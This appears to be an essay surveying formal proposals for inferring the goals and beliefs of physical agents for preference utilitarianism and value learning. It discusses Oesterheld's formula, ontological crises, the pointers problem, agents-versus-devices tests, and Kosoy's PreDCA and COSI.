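Oesterheld's formula has an advantage here, because a full physical description includes how often the machines pay out and what happens inside the agent's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which knowing what happens in the brain would help. Alice decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. For this hand, the two reward functions are opposites. If her brain estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below half, she wants Bob to win.

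The formula's data are the structure itself, so they include any differences in how two brains work internally. But the likelihood measures how suitable a structure is for achieving a goal, and two brains that bring about the same results are equally suitable. To distinguish them, Oesterheld would need a likelihood that also depended on how a brain reaches its decisions.

### Wishes about friends and ghosts

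To learn anything from Alice's brain, we have to know which of its states represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner. Human goals generally concern things like friends, meetings and money, but a list of cell states has no entries for these.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, discussed a version of this problem for artificial agents. A programmer might give a machine the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which the machine understands in terms of moving atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows what its goal means. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. The problem of finding what the old goal refers to in the new model is known as ontology identification.

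De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that there are five positions. De Blanc wrote a program to search for a translation between the old and new models that would make each predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best of ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The goal carried over, as hoped, to the right-hand end of the longer corridor. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is computationally infeasible for large models.

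Oesterheld's formula has no translation step, so a wish for friendship can enter it only as a program that takes the states of all the cells over time and returns a number. Such a program would be long because it would have to pick out people, affection and loyalty from cell states. Suppose it needs 10,000 bits more than a crude program that rewards two human-shaped patterns for staying close together. The simplicity prior then makes the crude goal 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. Maya's brain contains enough detail to overcome this if enough of that detail makes sense only under the real goal. Her habit of writing to a friend abroad and her indifference to strangers who stand next to her on the bus would both count. Where both goals would lead a chooser to pick the same brain, the formula favors the crude one. It might therefore get ordinary friendship roughly right and still go wrong in unusual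 situations that her brain is not prepared for.

A program could save space by referring to the way Maya's brain already recognizes friendship. The easiest way is to assign high utility whenever her brain registers that she has a friend, whether or not she has one. The likelihood counts against this goal, since a chooser who cared only about the belief would pick a brain that always held it. A better program would refer to whatever Maya's concept of friendship stands for in the world, but that would have to be specified.

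In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values concern things people infer rather than directly observe, and that people care about the actual state of those things, not their own estimates of it. In his example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if their pictures include mass graves, and the AI concludes that she prefers that genocides go unreported. Oesterheld's formula avoids this mistake once it has the right utility function, because u(h) depends on what really happens. But finding that function requires answering Wentworth's question of what in the world, if anything, corresponds to the things in a person's model of it.

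Sometimes nothing in the physical world corresponds to what an agent values. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A man might, for example, leave food on an altar every evening for his ancestors' ghosts. If the laws of physics allow no ghosts, the goal "the ghosts are content" has the same utility in every possible history. A chooser with that goal has no reason to pick a man who cooks for ghosts, so the goal explains his brain no better than indifference does. Since the posteriors must sum to 1, other goals receive the probability, perhaps including the goal of having food on the altar at dusk. The formula would then favour worlds with full altars, even if the man would stop cooking once he learned there were no ghosts. We might prefer to say that nothing can satisfy his wish, or to ask what he would want if he knew the truth, but Oesterheld's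 formula does neither. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. That seems a sensible place to start, although it would add human psychology to a formula meant for any collection of cells.

Wentworth also points out that even a perfect reasoner's behaviour does not reveal all her values. Maya may hope that a school friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere. If nothing she does can affect this friend, no arrangement of her cells makes the hope more likely to come true than any other, so under causal decision theory her brain is no evidence that she has it. This matters to a preference utilitarian, who thinks such wishes count even if Maya never finds out whether they came true.

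### Beliefs are harder still

Oesterheld's 2018 formula for happiness depends on beliefs as well as preferences:

H(a@i) = Σᵤ P(u | a@i) · E[u(h) | a]

Here a is the agent's physical configuration, and E[u(h) | a] is the average utility over possible histories, weighted by their probability given that a exists.

Oesterheld tests this on Bob, who knows the local accident rate and how far he drives. These imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash within a year. But Bob neglects such statistics and thinks he drives better than average, so he puts the chance at 0.0001%. He therefore feels safer, and is happier, than the formula implies. A person's body also contains information that she cannot access. An undetected tumour is part of her physical configuration, so it lowers her happiness under the formula even while she feels well. Oesterheld thinks the assumption of rationality escapes "immediate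 and outright refutation" for preferences, but he admits that it "seems to fail" for beliefs.

If the formula gets a person's beliefs wrong, it will probably get their preferences wrong too, because people act on both together. Suppose Bob drives fast because he thinks crashes are rarer than they are. If the formula treats him as knowing the true odds, his driving will suggest that he doesn't much mind dying.

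The happiness formula also conflicts with the simplest evidential version of the likelihood. An evidential chooser who wants u picks a structure for which E[u(h) | a] is high, and the formula uses the same expectation to measure happiness. The likelihood would therefore tend to assign agents goals that they have reason to think are fulfilled, and almost everyone would be rated as content. For example, a chooser who wanted a healthy environment would not pick a brain full of bad news about it, so the memories of Anna, the environmentalist, would count as evidence that she does not care about the environment.

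The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although winning the lottery delights people mainly at first. Oesterheld considers counting recent changes in belief instead, but that would require deciding which earlier structure was the same person.

Oesterheld suggests ignoring the irrelevant physical details of an organism and looking at the algorithm it runs to find its beliefs, and perhaps its preferences. This would help with several of the cases above. Bob's algorithm would include his estimate of 0.0001% but not an undetected tumour. Alice's would show whether she was going by the cards or by Bob's manner. Maya's might contain both a wish to arrive at nine and a belief that the walk takes twenty minutes, which would explain her lateness without implying that she wants to be late. But Oesterheld also notes that it is difficult to say when a physical system is performing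 a particular computation, so we would first need a way to identify the algorithm that the organism's cells are running.

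## Which structures should count as agents?

Maya and Bob are clearly agents. But Oesterheld also counts every other finite set of cells as an agent, and relies on the meaningless sets turning out to be indifferent. We can check how well this works in the two-cell example.

### How meaningless structures outvote agents

Suppose that several pairs of cells sit beside the same two machines, that only one machine can run, and that the posteriors from the earlier table apply to each pair. Adding up the welfare of the pairs gives these totals:

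| Pairs in the world | Only machine A runs | Only machine B runs |
|---|---|---|
| one 11, one 01 | 0.574 | 0.535 |
| one 11, two 01s | 0.633 | 0.888 |
| one 11, five 00s | 0.900 | 0.951 |

With one 11 pair and one 01 pair, A wins because 11 is stronger evidence for goal A than 01 is for goal B. Adding a second 01 pair makes B win, even though each 01 is more likely to want nothing (0.588) than to want B (0.353).

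The last row is harder to accept. The structure 00 starts neither machine, and its posterior for indifference is 0.769. It still leans towards B by 0.077, but only because a chooser who wants B is slightly more likely to pick 00 by mistake than one who wants A. Five such pairs outweigh the one pair that looks designed for something. Since the formula counts structures at every time step, a single 00 that lasts five steps also outweighs an 11 that lasts one.

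More generally, if a structure provides no evidence about goals, its posteriors equal the priors. It then adds to the total what the prior alone would, which favours histories that do well on goals with short programs. Opposite goals partly cancel, because a few extra characters turn a program for u into one for 1 − u. They would cancel exactly if the prior gave both the same probability. The simplicity prior doesn't guarantee this, but one could require it. Structures that provide no evidence would then not affect any comparison between histories, though structures that provide a little evidence, like 00, still could.

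Orderly objects are harder to rule out as agents than random ones. For example, an indifferent chooser would turn on every cell in a row of 100 with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while a chooser who wanted them on would almost certainly do so. If that goal takes 40 more bits to describe than indifference, the posterior odds favour it by about 2⁶⁰ to 1. On these assumptions, the formula counts the row as an agent whose only preference, already satisfied, is for its cells to be on.

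The blogger niplav (2023) raised a similar objection to preference utilitarianism in general. If behaviour is all that matters, every physical system has preferences, and a system in equilibrium seems to have achieved them, which niplav calls nonsensical. Oesterheld's formula considers more than behaviour, but the example of the row of cells suggests that the objection still applies. The formula's only alternative to having a goal is indifference, which predicts disorder, so an ordered structure such as a crystal looks purposeful.

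Overlapping sets are a further complication, because the sum includes every non-empty subset of cells, and twenty cells have 1,048,575 of them. Some contain most of an agent, and others contain an agent together with irrelevant cells. If we add to our pair a cell that affects neither machine, every likelihood halves but the posteriors stay the same, so the set of three has the same goals as the pair.

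In a finite world, a quarter of all sets of cells contain both cells of a given pair, but only about one in a million contain all the cells of a given 20-cell object. Small agents therefore get far more weight than large ones if an object's goal is apparent only when all its cells are present. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik had instead suggested that larger systems might deserve more weight. A brain might avoid the low weight given to large agents if half of its cells were enough to reveal what it wants.

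Oesterheld warned that there could be "trivial agents with trivial preferences that dominate comparison of different histories", and he accepted that such problems might lead people to revise or discard the formula. The examples above make this danger look real, but they don't settle whether trivial agents would dominate, because he did not specify the likelihoods.

### Agents that are easy to please

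The sum runs over whatever structures a history contains, so one can raise it by changing the structures instead of satisfying their preferences. Suppose our pair holds 11 and machine A is broken, so only B runs. The pair's welfare is 0.182. Repairing A and running it in place of B would raise this to 0.515. If nobody can repair A, switching off one of the two cells raises the pair's welfare to 0.353, because the new structure is more likely to prefer what is already happening. Filling the grid with rows of on-cells might raise the sum even more.

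niplav describes a human version. Suppose parents could select embryos for a strong desire to have been born. A preference utilitarian who counts possible people would then seem obliged to produce as many such people as possible, even though they might not be any happier than we are. niplav adds that the being with the strongest possible preference for existing might not resemble a person at all. It might be an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

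Counting only the preferences that exist now would avoid some of this. However, niplav points out that someone might already have a preference for as many copies of that same preference as possible. If the copies count too, the best universe is full of them. Fixing a date and counting only preferences that exist then would prevent this, but the preferences of people born later would not count. niplav also worries that stable preferences include a preference for their own continuation, so satisfying them would leave little room for moral growth.

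Oesterheld's formula is vulnerable to most of this. It counts present people's wishes about the future, and most of these people would presumably object to a universe of diamond webs, but the webs would outnumber them.

### Agents and devices

An obvious remedy is to exclude things that we can explain just as well without goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to do this in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that maps its inputs to outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal that its outputs serve. They give each kind of description a prior probability of one half, then update by Bayes' rule on the system's behavior.

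They tested this in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle can move up, down, left or right. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Described as an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. The table gives the negative log likelihood of several paths under each description. A lower number means that the description explains the path better, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

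| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds are hundreds of millions to one that the circling triangle is a device, and about 900 to 1 that the triangle heading straight to a balloon is an agent. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, but it still counts as an agent's path because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction rule would have led there. Random movement fits both the agent and device descriptions badly, and its probability of being a device is 0.92.

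One path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A model of an agent with a single fixed goal explained the path worse than a model of a device did (92.14 against 64.49, where lower is better), but a model of an agent that can occasionally change its goal explained it much better (30.30). This matters for counting humans as agents, because they also change their goals.

Oesterheld's formula lacks the device description. Circling is orderly, so indifference explains it badly, but a simple reaction rule explains it well. A short rule that switches neighbouring cells on could also explain the row of 100 cells without assuming any wish to be on. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline, since "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go without searching ahead falls on the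 agent side, even though it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it mechanically.

The method has a problem with the simplicity prior. A program that works out the best route to a balloon and takes it is a rule from inputs to outputs, so it also counts as a device. The shortest device description is therefore longer than the shortest agent description by at most the length of a general planning program. That length limits the evidence for agency, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes long computations, or one that depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power.

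They also assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, which in the grid world is the triangle. In a cellular system, no agent is marked out in advance, so Oesterheld has to find the agent as well as its preferences.

### Where one thing ends

Martin Biehl worked on that half in his doctoral thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents* (2017). He considers patterns that can extend over several time steps as well as over space. He counts a pattern as an entity if, for every way of dividing it into parts, the probability of the whole is greater than the product of the probabilities of the parts, which means that each part makes the others more likely.

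For example, suppose two cells are each on half the time. If they are independent, both are on with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so they do not form an entity. If they always match, both are on with probability 0.5, so they do. A blinker and a blank cell a thousand squares away would normally not form an entity. Because an entity can extend through time, a blinker that lasts a thousand steps could count as one entity rather than a thousand.

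The test does not remove all overlap. If three cells always match, then when all three are on, they form an entity together, and so does each pair. The test also requires probabilities, so to use it in Oesterheld's deterministic world we would have to assign probabilities to the possible starting states. Many entities are also not agents. For example, the parts of a crystal make one another more likely too. Biehl also defined perception and action for entities, but we would still need a method like that of Orseau and colleagues to determine which entities have goals.

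### Looking for programs instead of cells

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy takes a different approach, close to Oesterheld's later idea of looking at the algorithm an organism runs. In her proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), an AI would work out which programs the universe is running, which of these are agents, and which of those agents could have prevented the AI from existing. It would then pursue a combination of the goals of the humans among them.

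The plan depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. Each hypothesis in the theory covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs, and it can leave some probabilities open. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the state of the world depends on the program's output. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.8 if a certain program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by half, so the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 0.5. The theory gives only a lower bound because a closer look at the world might reveal more traces of the program.

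To measure how intelligently a program pursues a given goal, the theory compares it with randomly chosen policies, where simpler policies are more likely. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the program scores 10 bits. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research, gives a related measure that could also be used to infer the goal. For each candidate goal, we find the length of the shortest program that achieves it at least as well as the agent does. We then subtract the length of the description of the goal and the agent's prior beliefs. The best candidate has the highest score.

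If only programs of 1,000 bits or more can match an agent at some goal, and the goal and beliefs take 300 bits to describe, the score is 700. This scoring rules out the greedy account of Maya, on which she wants to do exactly what she does. Describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing her behaviour, so the score is close to zero. A rock also scores close to zero. A program for doing nothing is very short, so no goal can give the rock a high score.

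A reader of the overview objected that a program that finds the best action by brute-force search can also be short, so a powerful planner might get a low score. Kosoy agreed and expects a realistic version to account for computing time, as Orseau and colleagues suggested for devices. She had also conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely. Readers found counterexamples, and she now says the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. She expects the goal inferred for an imperfect agent, such as a person, to be somewhat ambiguous.

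Under PreDCA, an AI gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please or by changing what existing people want, because it cannot create its own precursors. For a preference utilitarian, a serious drawback is that the AI would count no one born after it, and would count animals only as far as the human precursors care about them. Kosoy's test identifies the people an AI should serve, who are only some of the beings that have preferences.

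The best-known objection to infra-Bayesian physicalism is that it restricts the values an agent can have. In the theory's original form, an agent's utility can never fall when the universe runs more programs, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. It implies that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse. Many people can imagine fates worse than death, and a preference utilitarian would want to count them. Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses, including that the formalism is wrong and that we should accept the odd consequences. The overview now mentions a "seemingly satisfactory solution", and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with new definitions.

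Kosoy renamed PreDCA to Physicalist Superimitation and later to Computational Superimitation, or COSI. A superimitator infers an agent's goals from its policy and pursues them more effectively than the agent could. The simplest version serves one user, whom the AI identifies by the close causal loop between them, in which the user sees everything the AI outputs and the AI sees much of what the user does. COSI is still an informal outline, and Kosoy wants the theory to be much more developed before anyone builds a superintelligent AI on it. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought funding to hire a third researcher for the group working on COSI.

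June Ku's *MetaEthical.AI* (2019) assumes a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. For each brain, it looks for the decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses its behaviour well and makes it as rational as possible. Ku's method goes further than Oesterheld's in using a brain's internal workings to infer its beliefs and values, but it takes the list of brains as given.

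### Is there a fact to find?

All these methods assume that some goal-based descriptions of a system are better than others. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states. For example, a stone's behaviour can't rule out that it craves cheese, because a stone with that craving would have no way to get any.

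Matt MacDermott and colleagues could reply with the measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Assuming that the stone craves cheese does not help us predict its behaviour, so its goal-directedness towards cheese is zero. Anyone who uses the same model of the stone will get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that the model already specifies what counts as the system and what its options are, and that people may reasonably choose different models.

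Simon McGregor and colleagues, in *Formalising the Intentional Stance* (2024), treat goals and beliefs as an interpretation of a system that behaves as if it had them. They proved that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also proved that an interpretation of this kind can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic, whether or not it does anything clever. So the mere possibility of describing something as an agent probably can't determine whether it counts morally. A useful test would have to measure how much the description explains, as both Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues try to do.

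Such measures still depend on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call their probability of agency subjective, and Oesterheld says the same of his priors, which leave "our ethical imperative parametrized by these distributions". This dependence may matter little when the agent in question is a person. Kosoy expects that changing the programming language would hardly affect the goals inferred for a highly capable agent, whereas "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock".

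Disagreement about what rocks want doesn't affect a method that excludes them, but it can change the result of Oesterheld's sum, which includes them. Two people who chose different programming languages could agree about everything Maya wants and still disagree about which history is better because they attribute different preferences to the rocks.
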